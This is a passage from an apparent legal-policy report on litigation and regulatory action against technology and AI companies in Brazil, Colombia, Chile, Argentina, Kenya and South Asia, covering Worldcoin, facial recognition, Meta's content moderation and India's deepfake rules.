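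The Brazilian order is narrower than the Kenyan one. It doesn't forbid scanning or require the company to delete the data it already had. But it bans payment, which was presumably the main reason people queued, so it affects a central part of the business.

Colombia went furthest. World began scanning there in the first half of 2024, and the SIC ordered it to close less than two months after it opened its largest shop yet, in Bogotá, Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures* reported. The closure covers all processing of personal data in the country, with no conditions under which it may resume. The SIC also ruled that encrypting or fragmenting a biometric record does not make it anonymous if the system can still single the person out, according to Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*.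 This settles, for Colombia, the question left open in Kenya. Moss writes that no further appeal is possible, but the law firm Castillo Grau, in Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation and Tools for Humanity’s Biometric Data Operations*, specifies that no appeal remains within the administrative process, so the company may still be able to go to court. There is no public confirmation that it has erased the Colombian data.

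Spain's order was provisional. World then made a legally binding promise not to resume there until the end of the year or until the regulator in Bavaria, where it has its main European base, decided its case (UODO's *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii*).

These fixes are all local. In October 2026 World launched a tool that lets companies check that people on Zoom calls are human, and offered to put Orbs in clients' offices, Torpey reports. Against a company like this, a regulator that is willing to act is faster than a lawsuit. Kenya's regulator did act, but the company ignored it, and the lawsuit then added a court order that the company had to obey.

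### Cameras in the São Paulo metro

ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed interactive advertising doors in some stations in 2018. Cameras in the doors guessed passengers' age, gender and emotions to tailor the advertising. AdMobilize, an American firm, supplied the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. Access Now, a digital rights group, put the number of people affected at around 350,000.

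Idec, the consumer group that later complained about Meta's AI training, brought a public civil action the same year. It asked the court to end the collection, require the company to get express consent in future, and award at least R$100 million for collective harm (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo*, 2022).

The judge granted an urgent interim order against the cameras. After a request for clarification, the judge also required ViaQuatro to cover them with stickers to make sure it obeyed, according to Idec's English copy of the judgment. This was a clever addition because any passenger could see a sticker, while nobody outside ViaQuatro could tell whether a camera's software was running.

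ViaQuatro argued that the doors only detected faces and expressions and did not identify anyone, so this was not facial recognition. In May 2021 the trial court ruled that software that only detects faces also needs users' consent, and ordered the company to stop using it. The ruling on consent is probably the most useful part for other claimants, because sellers of "audience analytics" elsewhere make the same argument.

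Idec, the public defenders and the public prosecutors appealed for more money, and on 10 May 2023 the São Paulo appeal court raised the award fivefold to R$500,000 (about $100,000), according to Idec (2023). That was 0.5% of what Idec had claimed. Under the 1985 law, such awards go to a public fund rather than to the association that sued. The case took nearly five years, but the interim order gave passengers relief sooner.

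The order bound only ViaQuatro, so AdMobilize was free to sell its software elsewhere. The state company that owns São Paulo's other metro lines later developed its own facial recognition system, which a judge had to suspend separately in 2022 (Biometric Update's *Court orders suspension of facial recognition use in Sao Paulo metro*). The judge found that the company had not properly assessed the risks. The company said it would appeal.

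### Brain data in Chile

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, who had promoted the change as a senator, tested it in court in April 2022, after leaving office. He had bought Emotiv's Insight headset, which records electrical activity in the brain, and objected to the American company keeping his recordings.

Girardi used the *recurso de protección*, a fast constitutional claim that can be brought against private companies as well as the state. The Santiago appeal court rejected his claim. On 9 August 2023, 16 months after he filed, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour (OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling* (2023)). It held that storing the data violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy.

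Emotiv had to delete everything it had recorded from Girardi. The court also told Chile's public health institute and customs service to make sure the headset and the use of its data complied with the law. Customs had reported that the device lacked a required certificate because nobody had registered it (ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*).

The instruction to the two agencies could have helped other users, but in 2024 the health authority concluded that the ordinary rules for medical devices did not cover the Insight, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. The only certain result is therefore the deletion of Girardi's data. His case was quick and simple because he asked about his own data, but for the same reason it changed little for other Chilean users. They would have to file their own claims, though they could cite the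 Supreme Court's ruling.

### Buenos Aires, where the defendant was the city

In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began running facial recognition on street and metro cameras to find people wanted by the courts. The Argentine Computer Law Observatory (ODIA), a small NGO, sued the city, and the human rights group CELS and the Vía Libre Foundation supported the case.

The first judge, Roberto Gallardo, investigated the system himself. He found records for 15,459 people who were not on the list of those wanted for serious crimes, and hundreds of deleted records. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* reports that a local company, Danaide, won the contract six minutes after the tender. Gallardo could not discover who had made the face-matching algorithm, though Biometric Update had identified the maker in 2020 as NtechLab, a Russian company.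 The city then had him taken off the case.

In September 2022 another judge, Elena Liberatori, struck down the article of a city resolution that had put the system into operation. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) reports that the appeal court upheld her ruling in April 2023 and barred the city from restarting the system until it met a list of conditions.

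Both courts objected to how the city had introduced facial recognition, without the safeguards and oversight that its own law required. Neither held that police may never use it. The Association for Civil Rights (ADC), another Argentine NGO, had brought a broader challenge to the law itself and failed. In March 2022 the city's highest court narrowly refused to hear its appeal, according to ADC's *A missed opportunity to debate facial recognition in CABA* (2022).

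The case had little effect on the suppliers, Danaide and NtechLab. The defendant was the city, and the orders applied to it. The companies' system went out of use there, but no judge ruled on the algorithm's accuracy or on what either company could sell to others. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that similar systems were spreading through Argentina's provinces by the end of 2025. A claimant who wants to change a supplier's behaviour has to sue the supplier, and must first identify it. The obvious first step is a freedom of information request for the contract.

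The case still achieved a lot for people in Buenos Aires. In February 2024 a court kept the system off because the city and the NGOs had not agreed on how to audit it (Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*). The oversight commission the city's legislature was supposed to create still did not exist in 2026, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*.

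### What a judge can check

An order to switch something off is the easiest kind to supervise. In São Paulo, the stickers let people see that the order was being obeyed. If a company has to remove a chatbot feature, anyone with an account can check by trying to use it. The order should identify the feature by what it does, because a company can quickly rename a product.

Deletion is harder to prove, since a photograph can't show that a file is gone. An NGO should ask for more than the Kenyan claimants got: a sworn statement from a named executive, a list of every type of record and every contractor that held copies, an inspection by an independent expert, and a report filed in court. It should also ask the judge to have the data preserved until the case ends, as the Kenyan commissioner did.

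Courts can also order the release of source code. In 2025 Colombia's Constitutional Court told a government agency to give the code of CoronApp, its Covid-19 app, to a researcher who had brought a *tutela*. A private company would claim that its code is a trade secret, which is a stronger objection than the agency had. Even after the code is released, it is hard to check that it is the version in use. Code also does not show what happens to data afterwards. World's chief product officer cites its open-source code as a reason to trust the company, but Kenyans could not have learned from the code whether their scans were still on a server. For a system that learns from data, the code without the trained model reveals little about how the system behaves.

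Orders to redesign an algorithm are the hardest to enforce. An order to stop recommending hateful posts, for example, has no clear point at which the company has complied. The company constantly changes its ranking system, holds all the data on the effects, and can always say it is improving. A judge would need experts, a measure of success and years to check compliance. In Buenos Aires, the parties could not even agree on how to audit a system that did only one job.

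But the delay in Buenos Aires hurt only the city, because the courts had ordered the system to stay off until the city met the conditions. If they had let it run while the city made improvements, the cameras would have kept scanning throughout the dispute. The Kenyan judge similarly barred World from scanning until it had done a proper assessment. An NGO that wants a redesign should therefore ask the court to suspend the feature until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, and let the company work out how to fix it.

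This works for a single feature, but a judge is unlikely to switch off Facebook's whole feed while Meta rebuilds it. In a constitutional case, the company would argue, with some force, that a shutdown would silence millions of users. The former moderators and victims of incitement who are suing Meta in Kenya face that difficulty. For a large system, the realistic request is for measurable steps, such as a set number of reviewers who read Amharic, a deadline in hours for answering reports, and a regular published audit.

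## Bringing a foreign company before a local court: the Kenyan cases against Meta

Three groups of claimants have sued Meta in Nairobi since 2022, and each time the company has argued that Kenyan courts have no power over it. The courts have refused to dismiss any of the cases on that ground. But no Kenyan judge has yet decided what Meta must do about its feed or its moderators' working conditions, and there is no public sign that any of the cases has reached trial.

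### Who sued, and what they want

Daniel Motaung, a South African, reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama. His contract, signed in February 2019, paid 60,000 shillings a month (then about $600) and placed disputes under Kenyan law and the jurisdiction of Kenyan courts. In May 2022 he sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish, in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. Suing on behalf of himself and the other moderators Sama hired, he alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health care. He asked for 16 orders, including a declaration that the companies had violated the moderators' constitutional rights. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the case centres on better mental health support, similar to what Facebook offers workers in other countries.

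Motaung first emailed a letter of demand to the companies. A Nairobi law firm replied that it acted for Meta, and later accepted delivery of the lawsuit. A different firm then appeared for Meta under protest and argued that nobody had properly served the company. The judge agreed, according to Kenya Law's *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023). The first firm's reply had encouraged Motaung to treat it as Meta's agent in Kenya, and he did not get permission to serve Meta abroad until 20 months after he sued.

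In January 2023, eight months after Motaung went to court, Sama told about 260 Facebook moderators that it was giving up the work and that their jobs would end on 31 March. It said it wanted to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision software. On 20 March, 43 of the moderators sued Sama, the two Meta companies and Majorel, the outsourcing firm taking over the work. More joined in April, and the court's list has 183 names, though newspapers usually say 185. According to Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), the moderators call the redundancies a sham meant to punish them for Motaung's lawsuit, and say that Majorel took on the work on condition that it hired nobody from Sama. They want their jobs back, compensation and a ruling that their non-disclosure agreements are invalid.

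Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) summarises two moderators' sworn statements about the work. Mahlet Yilma applied from Ethiopia in 2019 for a job as an Amharic-speaking call centre agent, and learned only during training in Nairobi that she would be moderating Facebook. She had to judge between 500 and 1,000 items a day, at under a minute each on average. She asked Sama for day shifts in 2019, and it gave her one week of them. In 2021 a psychiatrist diagnosed her with insomnia related to her working hours. Many of her colleagues were also foreigners, and some were refugees.

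The third suit is about what Facebook showed its users. Abrham Meareg's father, Meareg Amare, was a chemistry professor from Ethiopia's Tigrayan minority. During the war of 2020 to 2022 between the federal government and Tigrayan forces, Facebook users called him a snake and accused him of links to the Tigrayan party. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first such post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, says that similar posts about him make it unsafe to go home to Ethiopia.

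Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute, the NGO that later won the case over Worldcoin's iris scans, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. According to Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), they allege that Facebook's algorithm recommends incitement to users in Kenya, that Meta fails to remove it, and that the company treats Africans worse than users elsewhere. They want Meta to demote viral hatred, employ enough moderators who know the local languages and context, and pay into a fund for victims.

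The press has reported the sums inconsistently. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that the moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, which would be more than $8 million each. In court, Majorel's lawyer put their claim at 1 million shillings each, about $7,700, or roughly $1.4 million for everyone on the list. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* gives a third figure, 10 million shillings. The petition claims damages under several headings, so the total may be higher than Majorel's lawyer suggested, but the Associated Press figure almost certainly belongs to the Ethiopian case, whose claimants announced a fund of 200 billion shillings, worth about $1.6 billion in December 2022. Later reports gave figures as high as $2.4 billion. Exchange rates don't explain the increase, because the shilling has since lost a little of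 its value.

The Ethiopian case is *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, petition E541 of 2022. Nothias calls it *Arendse*, which is the moderators' suit, so the names are worth checking before citing either case.

### Permission to serve papers abroad

A claimant who sues a foreign company in Kenya generally needs the court's permission ("leave") to serve the papers in another country. Under the civil procedure rules, a judge may grant it if, for example, the foreign company is a "necessary or proper party" to a suit against somebody already served in Kenya. Sama had an office in Nairobi, so the moderators could bring Meta before the court by suing Sama as well.

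The claimant asks the court for permission to send the court papers abroad, with a sworn statement that the defendant is believed to be in a particular country. If the judge agrees, the claimant sends the papers there. The Court of Appeal held in 2019 that a Kenyan court acquires jurisdiction over a foreign defendant only after these steps. The defendant can still appear and dispute the court's jurisdiction.

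Motaung did not apply for leave at first. He argued that he didn't need it because Meta already did business in Kenya, where it sold advertising and paid tax. Judge Jacob Gakeri rejected this argument on 6 February 2023. He held that Motaung had to prove that the Meta companies had registered offices in Kenya and traded there in compliance with the Companies Act, and found that most of the documents were internet printouts that had not been properly authenticated. He concluded that the court had not yet assumed jurisdiction over Meta, but kept the company in the case so that Motaung could apply for leave.

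In this ruling, the judge did not accept Motaung's argument that Meta's extensive operations in Kenya gave the court jurisdiction over the company. Nothias reports that argument as the court's finding, but the words he quotes come from the judge's summary of it.

The judge's test is hard to defend. If the only way to prove that a company trades in Kenya is to show that it has registered there, a company that breaks the law by not registering becomes harder to sue. The judge's point about authentication is fairer, because a certified copy of an official document, like the Ugandan budget report that listed Google as a taxpayer, would have been better evidence than a web page.

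Motaung applied for leave on the day of the ruling. Meta appealed, and in April 2023 it asked the Court of Appeal to halt the case until the appeal was over. The judges refused on 28 July because the lower court might still refuse leave, and Meta could appeal again if leave was granted (Kenya Law, *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another*, 2023). Gakeri granted leave on 23 January 2024, and Motaung then served Meta by international courier and email.

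The dismissed moderators avoided this delay by asking for leave when they filed their petition, and Judge Nduma granted it the same day. Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute got leave to serve Meta in California in April 2023, four months after filing. A claimant should therefore apply for leave on the first day, even if the company plainly does business in the country, because the claimant can still argue later that the company was present all along.

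### Why Meta's objections failed

Meta's main objection is that its companies are American and Irish, have no office in Kenya and do not trade there, so Kenyan courts and the Kenyan constitution have no authority over them. In the moderators' case, Judge Nduma answered on 20 April 2023 that a court acts outside its territory only if the alleged violations happened abroad. The claimants alleged that these violations happened in Nairobi, in a workspace Meta provided. He added that it made no difference whether the workspace was physical or virtual.

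Meta appealed in both moderation cases and lost both appeals on 20 September 2024. According to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the three appeal judges held that Meta's objections rested on factual claims, such as where it does business and whom it employs, rather than on the court's power to hear employment cases. Meta had filed no sworn evidence for those claims when it asked the lower court to dismiss the suits. The judges held that such facts need a full hearing, and that until then a judge should throw out a suit only if it is plainly hopeless.

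This is narrower than the headlines that Meta could be sued in Kenya. The appeal judges did not decide whether Meta does business in the country or whether the constitution binds it. They left both questions for the trial, where Meta can raise its objection again. Motaung's lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, had pointed to Facebook's millions of Kenyan users and the digital services tax that she said Meta pays. She also cited an Australian ruling that an American games company did business in Australia because it had many paying customers there.

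Meta also says that it never employed the moderators, which is its best argument. Their contracts name Sama, and Sama accepts that it was the employer. Meta's lawyer said it would be wrong to impose the terms of a contract on a company that had not signed it. The moderators answer that Meta wrote the rules they applied, sent them each post through its own software, and used that software to track their time and grade their work. Nduma held that someone who controls another person's work can violate that person's rights without a contract between them. Mutemi also cited a 2005 Court of Appeal ruling that a company which assigns and supervises outsourced work can't escape liability when the work causes harm. But nobody has yet produced Meta's contract with Sama in court, and that document should show who controlled what.

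In the Ethiopian case, Meta also argued that under its terms of service, users' disputes go to American courts. It combined this with constitutional avoidance, a doctrine that tells judges not to decide a dispute on constitutional grounds if an ordinary rule, such as contract law, can settle it. Meta added that the harm had happened in Ethiopia to Ethiopians, and that Sama had stopped moderating content for the company in March 2023.

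On 3 April 2025 the High Court rejected these arguments too. According to a summary by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, the court held that the petition concerned fundamental rights and went well beyond a contract between a website and its users. It also held that Kenya's constitution binds everyone within the country, and it left for trial the disputed question of how far Meta's conduct was connected to Kenya. Gathimba adds that the court relied on the moderation centre in Nairobi, which was still operating when the claimants filed. If they had filed four months later, Meta could have said that it had nothing left in Kenya.

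### Interim orders, mediation and contempt

The moderators did win strong protection early on. On 2 June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Meta was their principal employer and Sama only its agent. His interim orders did the following:

- stopped Meta and Sama from ending the moderators' contracts, and extended any that were about to expire;
- barred Meta from hiring replacements through Majorel unless the moderators kept their jobs;
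- required Meta, Sama and the Irish company to provide proper psychiatric care;
- required them to sort out the foreign moderators' immigration papers and protect them from deportation.

In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, but it had failed by October. The moderators, who said the companies had stopped paying them, then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt. A judge refused on 7 December, finding that the companies had not deliberately defied the orders.

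On 20 September 2024, three appeal judges rejected Meta's appeals on jurisdiction and cancelled all of Ongaya's orders. Newspapers abroad mostly reported only Meta's defeat, and Nothias also leaves out the cancellation. In Kenya, Muthoni (2024) reported both decisions in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*.

Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) explains why. A judge deciding on an interim order has to ask whether the claimant has a good arguable case, whether money could repair the harm, and, if in doubt, which side would suffer more. Ongaya had gone further and decided who the employer was, which was a question for the trial. He had also struck out Meta's and Majorel's sworn statements over defects in how they were signed. Meta's was dated a month after it was filed. Some of his orders required the companies to act, which needs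 a stronger case than an order to leave things as they are. The appeal judges also objected that extending every contract until judgment gave the moderators much of what they were suing for.

Mutemi had argued that article 23 of the constitution lets a judge grant any suitable remedy in a rights case. The judges called the argument attractive but said this power is not unlimited, because the companies also have a right to a fair hearing.

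The orders also affected the moderators Majorel had hired. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reported that about 500 jobs were at stake in the dispute. Majorel told the appeal judges that the orders had stopped its moderation work and that it had dismissed more than 200 people in December 2023. An NGO that asks a court to freeze a contract should expect the replacement workers to suffer and should plan beforehand what to tell them.

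A narrower request would probably have survived the appeal, such as one asking the companies to preserve records, not to punish anyone for suing, and to do nothing that would force witnesses out of Kenya before they testified. The claimants also needed more medical evidence. Sama's lawyer said that they had produced one report, about one person's insomnia, and the appeal judges repeated the point. By December 2024 the moderators had filed a psychiatrist's findings that 144 of them had post-traumatic stress disorder, in most cases severe. If Ongaya had seen those findings, the order for psychiatric care would have been much easier to defend.

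### Several judges for the Ethiopian case

One High Court judge normally hears a constitutional petition. If the case raises a substantial question of law, the judge can certify this, and the chief justice then appoints an uneven number of judges, at least three, to hear it. Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute asked for a larger bench on the day they filed. Meta supported the request in July 2023, but by November it had changed law firms, withdrawn its support and asked the court to throw out the case.

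The judge granted the claimants' request in the ruling of April 2025. He found that no Kenyan court had settled these questions:

- whether a platform is liable when its AI systems amplify harmful posts;
- whether such systems discriminate between regions of the world;
- whether a Kenyan court can rule on a decision made in Kenya that harms people in another country, or one made abroad that harms people in Kenya.

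A decision by three or more judges carries more weight than a decision by one, and is harder for a company to dismiss as one judge's eccentric view. But the court must find several judges who are free at the same time. One of the organisations supporting the request for a larger bench quoted an earlier Kenyan ruling in which the court acknowledged that such a bench can need more money and time. An NGO whose client needs a quick order is probably better off with one judge.

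The case returned to the High Court on 12 November 2026, 19 months after the ruling, again to argue about procedure. The claimants had asked to add new evidence, and Meta opposed the request. The court's decision is not publicly known. The request makes sense because a lot of useful material appeared after December 2022. In October 2023 Amnesty International published a report on Meta's part in the abuses in northern Ethiopia, and the internal documents that Frances Haugen copied became available on a public website. Gathimba cites one that describes Facebook preferring "soft actions" over removing hateful posts, so as not to reduce engagement. The evidence may matter for more than compensation, since she also reports that the truce in Tigray has collapsed.

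### The Kenyan government's position

Kenya's attorney general and its ministries of labour, health and foreign affairs are interested parties in the moderators' case. Their lawyer stayed neutral when Meta appealed on jurisdiction. In the appeal against the June 2023 orders, she sided with the companies, arguing that extending expired contracts would unjustly enrich the moderators.

Ongaya had also ordered five public bodies to review Kenya's labour laws and report on whether they suited digital work, according to Mwananchi's *How cases against technology giants could shape digital jobs in Kenya*. The appeal judges cancelled that order along with the rest. The newspaper also reports two related disputes that began outside the courts. ByteDance received a letter threatening a lawsuit over the treatment of TikTok's moderators and denied the allegations. Workers on OpenAI's ChatGPT petitioned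 the National Assembly.

President William Ruto has sided more openly with the industry. He told a public meeting in Nairobi in December 2024 that the lawsuits against Sama had bothered him, and that the government had changed the law so that nobody could take such firms to court again. He was referring to a business laws bill, then still before parliament, that would shield the foreign clients of outsourcing firms from claims by the firms' workers. Gathimba argues in an opinion article that the government is eager for outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side.

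The government is right to care about those jobs, since many young Kenyans cannot find formal work and a client that fears lawsuits in Nairobi can send its contract to another city. But the bill would leave a moderator with a claim only against the outsourcing firm, which may have little money and may close its local office, as Sama closed its moderation business. The bill also might not end the pending suits, because they rest largely on the constitution, which an ordinary statute can't override, and because Kenyan courts are reluctant to apply new laws to past events. Claimants in Kenya therefore have reason to plead constitutional rights alongside employment law.

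### The move to Ghana

Meta's African moderation work moved to Accra, Ghana, where British journalists reported in April 2025 that about 150 people were doing it for Majorel, by then part of the French group Teleperformance. Some of them described depression, insomnia and drug use, and one said the company had ended his contract after he tried to kill himself. Foxglove, which also supports the Kenyan suits, was preparing claims with a Ghanaian law firm, Agency Seven Seven. Teleperformance rejected the allegations and said it paid well above Ghana's minimum wage and employed its own mental health professionals. No ruling in Ghana is publicly known.

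Ghana's constitution also gives claimants a way to sue a company directly, because article 12 requires private companies to respect fundamental rights "where applicable to them", much as South Africa's constitution does. A Ghanaian judge could treat the Kenyan appeal rulings as persuasive but would not have to follow them, so Meta can make all its arguments about jurisdiction again. The evidence from Nairobi would be more useful, because moderators' descriptions of Meta's software, targets and rules could help to show that Meta controls the work in the same way wherever it is done.

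It isn't clear that the lawsuits drove the work out of Kenya. Sama withdrew eight months after Motaung sued. The moderators call this retaliation, while Sama gives a business reason. Majorel says the June 2023 orders stopped it from doing the work in Nairobi, which would be reason enough to do it in another country. Whatever the motive, Kenya ended up with fewer jobs of this kind, and the ones that moved did not improve.

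### What has changed, and how long it has taken

| | Motaung | Dismissed moderators | Ethiopian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | May 2022 | 20 March 2023 | 14 December 2022 |
| Leave to serve Meta abroad | 23 January 2024 | 20 March 2023 | April 2023 |
| First refusal to dismiss the case against Meta | 6 February 2023 | 20 April 2023 | 3 April 2025 |
| Meta's appeal on jurisdiction dismissed | 20 September 2024 | 20 September 2024 | No appeal ruling known |
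| Time since filing, by early December 2026 | 4 years 7 months | 3 years 8 months | Nearly 4 years |

There is no public evidence that the suits have led Meta to change how it ranks posts, pays moderators' employers or cares for moderators. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, and promised less "censorship". Sama, by contrast, no longer moderates content, and its chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told the BBC in 2023 that she regretted taking the work.

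The claimants have obtained a precedent that helps people suing any foreign platform or AI company in Kenya, whether or not Motaung and the others eventually win. Kenya's lower courts must follow the Court of Appeal, so a foreign company can no longer expect to get out of a case at the start just by saying that it is foreign and has no business in the country.

Meta's objections explain only part of the delay. Its appeals in the moderation cases took about 19 months but did not formally stop proceedings, because the Court of Appeal refused to pause Motaung's case and no court is known to have paused the moderators' case. More than two years have passed since Meta lost those appeals. The Ethiopian claimants waited almost 28 months for a ruling on whether the court could hear their case. Crowded court lists, changes of judge and the failed mediation added to the delay. Judge Nduma complained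 in 2023 that almost every other case in his court began with a dispute over jurisdiction.

Delay harms claimants more than it harms Meta. In 2023 Motaung said that the court had still not heard a request he made a year earlier to preserve evidence and witnesses, and that the companies were dismissing the moderators he wanted to testify. Foreign moderators without work permits may have to leave Kenya, and witnesses forget details. To limit delay, the next claimant can cite the 2024 rulings on the first day and ask the judge to set a trial date and hear any disputed facts about jurisdiction at the trial.

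## Asking a court to make the government act: public interest cases in South Asia

Meta has spent years disputing whether Kenyan courts have power over it. Petitioners in South Asia usually avoid that argument by suing their own government, which can't deny that it operates in the country. They ask a judge to make ministers regulate platforms or AI, or to stop the police from using a company's product. But they then depend on the government to deal with the company, and the government may use the court's order for its own purposes.

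### Why the state is the defendant

India's constitution gives petitioners two routes to court. Article 32 lets them go straight to the Supreme Court, but only over fundamental rights, such as equality, free expression, personal liberty and, since a ruling by nine judges in 2017, privacy. Article 226 lets them go to a state's High Court, which can enforce other legal rights too.

Most fundamental rights bind only the state, which article 12 defines as the government, the legislatures and bodies under government control. In *Kaushal Kishor* (2023), four of five Supreme Court judges held that people can also enforce free expression and personal liberty against private parties. In principle, that lets an Indian sue X or OpenAI for breach of privacy. But the judges left it unclear how such a claim would work, and the dissenting judge thought that people should use ordinary civil claims against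 each other. A High Court can also give orders to a private body that performs a public duty, but a chatbot maker would deny that it has one. Suing the state and adding the company as a second defendant is therefore safer.

In *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026), A. A. Rahim, a member of parliament, objected to Delhi Police scanning the faces of student protesters that summer with a surveillance van made by CP Plus and smart glasses made by Dimension NXG. He sued the home ministry, the police, the national crime records agency and both companies. He wants the court to stop the police from scanning peaceful protests until parliament passes a law allowing it. He also wants it to make the companies state under oath what data they hold, preserve it until the case ends, then delete it, and never train a product on it.

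The petition describes all the defendants as arms of the state, which the two companies can easily dispute. On 13 August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear it together with earlier petitions on the subject, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*.

| Country | Provision | Court | Who may petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Article 32 | Supreme Court | Anyone acting in the public interest, over fundamental rights only |
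| India | Article 226 | High Courts | The same, and over other legal rights too |
| Pakistan | Article 199 | High Courts | An "aggrieved person", a test that judges sometimes relax in public interest cases |
| Nepal | Article 133 | Supreme Court | Any citizen, over an unconstitutional law or a dispute of public concern |
| Bangladesh | Article 102 | High Court Division of the Supreme Court | A "person aggrieved", which since the 1990s has included groups acting for the public |

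Since November 2025, a new Federal Constitutional Court in Pakistan has heard petitions on matters of public importance that used to go to the Supreme Court. The provisions for public interest petitions in Pakistan and Bangladesh allow orders to "any person or authority", which could include a company. Petitioners in both countries still mostly name ministries and the telecoms regulator. This limits what a court order can achieve, because a telecoms regulator can tell local internet providers to block Facebook but can't redesign its feed.

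### The deepfake petitions in Delhi

Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, petitioned the Delhi High Court in 2023 over deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people, made with AI. Rajat Sharma, the editor-in-chief of India TV, and Kanchan Nagar, a model, brought similar cases. Sharma wanted the government to block public access to apps that make deepfakes. Nagar wanted a ban on using people's likenesses commercially without their consent.

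The judges gave instructions to a government committee on deepfakes but never ordered the government to make a rule. Their November 2024 order, published by the Delhi High Court, quotes the IT ministry's report that it had set up the committee on 20 November. The judges told the ministry to name the committee's members. They told the committee to study other countries' laws, particularly in the EU, to hear from platforms, telecoms companies, victims and websites that offer deepfakes, and to report "preferably within three months", as quoted by LawStreet Journal.

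Four months later the committee had met twice and wanted three more months, according to The Week's *Deepfakes* (2025). The judges agreed and set the next hearing for 21 July 2025.

The ministry published draft rules in October 2025 and final rules on 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), platforms must label AI-generated material, attach information about its origin, do more to detect unlawful material themselves, and remove it within three hours of being notified.

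There is some evidence that the petitions contributed to the rules. The ministry's report to the Delhi judges had already stressed disclosure and labelling (Vajiram & Ravi, *Govt Report to Delhi HC Stresses Deepfake Content Disclosure & Labeling*), and the rules require both. The Supreme Court also treated the Delhi case as the main one. In May 2025 it declined to hear a parallel petition and told the petitioner to join the Delhi case (Supreme Court of India, 2025). In December it closed another, *Aarati Sah v. Union of India*, because the draft rules were already out for comment.

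But the ministry had announced in November 2023 that it meant to regulate deepfakes, as The Tribune noted when it reported Sharma's complaint about the delay. By early 2026 it also had other reasons to hurry, as it was already pressing X over Grok. The petitioners did not get some of their biggest demands. Apps that make deepfakes are still available, and India has no licensing authority for powerful AI models, which the petitioners in *Aarati Sah* had asked for. The petitions probably helped to keep the issue from stalling and made the ministry explain itself in public, but it might well have written much the same rules without them.

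Even so, the rules apply to every platform that serves Indians, which no lawsuit against a single company could have achieved.

### Faster removal of all content

The petitioners complained about deepfakes, but the government's new removal deadlines cover everything users post. It shortened them from 24–36 hours to 2–3 hours, according to *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026).

The Internet Freedom Foundation, the Indian NGO that got the facial recognition figures from Delhi Police, objected to the rules' short deadlines, saying they leave no time for a person to review a post, so platforms will remove too much automatically. It also objected to the wider range of prohibited content, and to provisions that let platforms reveal a user's identity to a private complainant without a judge's approval.

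The objection about deadlines seems the strongest, since automated moderation already makes so many mistakes in languages such as Tamil. A company also risks its legal protection if it leaves an unlawful post up, but risks very little if it removes a lawful one. Victims do need fast removal, as did the South African schoolchildren whose images spread on Instagram. A two-hour deadline for intimate images alone would have met that need without affecting political posts.

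The courts have not consistently resisted the government on this. In September 2025 X lost a Karnataka High Court case against Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send removal notices to platforms. In 2026 an Indian court told platforms to join the portal and meet the new deadlines (SCC Online, 2026).

### Facial recognition in Telangana

Two police officers stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, on his motorbike in Hyderabad in 2021. They told him and his father-in-law to take off their masks and photographed their faces with a tablet, The Record reported. Masood sent the police a legal notice and got no answer. He then petitioned the Telangana High Court, arguing that no law authorised facial recognition technology, that the police didn't need it, and that nothing prevented its misuse. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an NGO, helped to draft the petition, according to its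 article *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT*. In January 2022 the court told the state to respond.

The police answered with a sworn statement, which MediaNama (2023) reviewed. They said they photograph only people acting suspiciously or likely to be involved in a crime, and compare the pictures with a national police database. They denied tracking the public and said the system was separate from the city's street cameras, although officers could match camera footage in specific cases. They cited their general power to prevent crime and two statutes on identifying prisoners as their legal authority.

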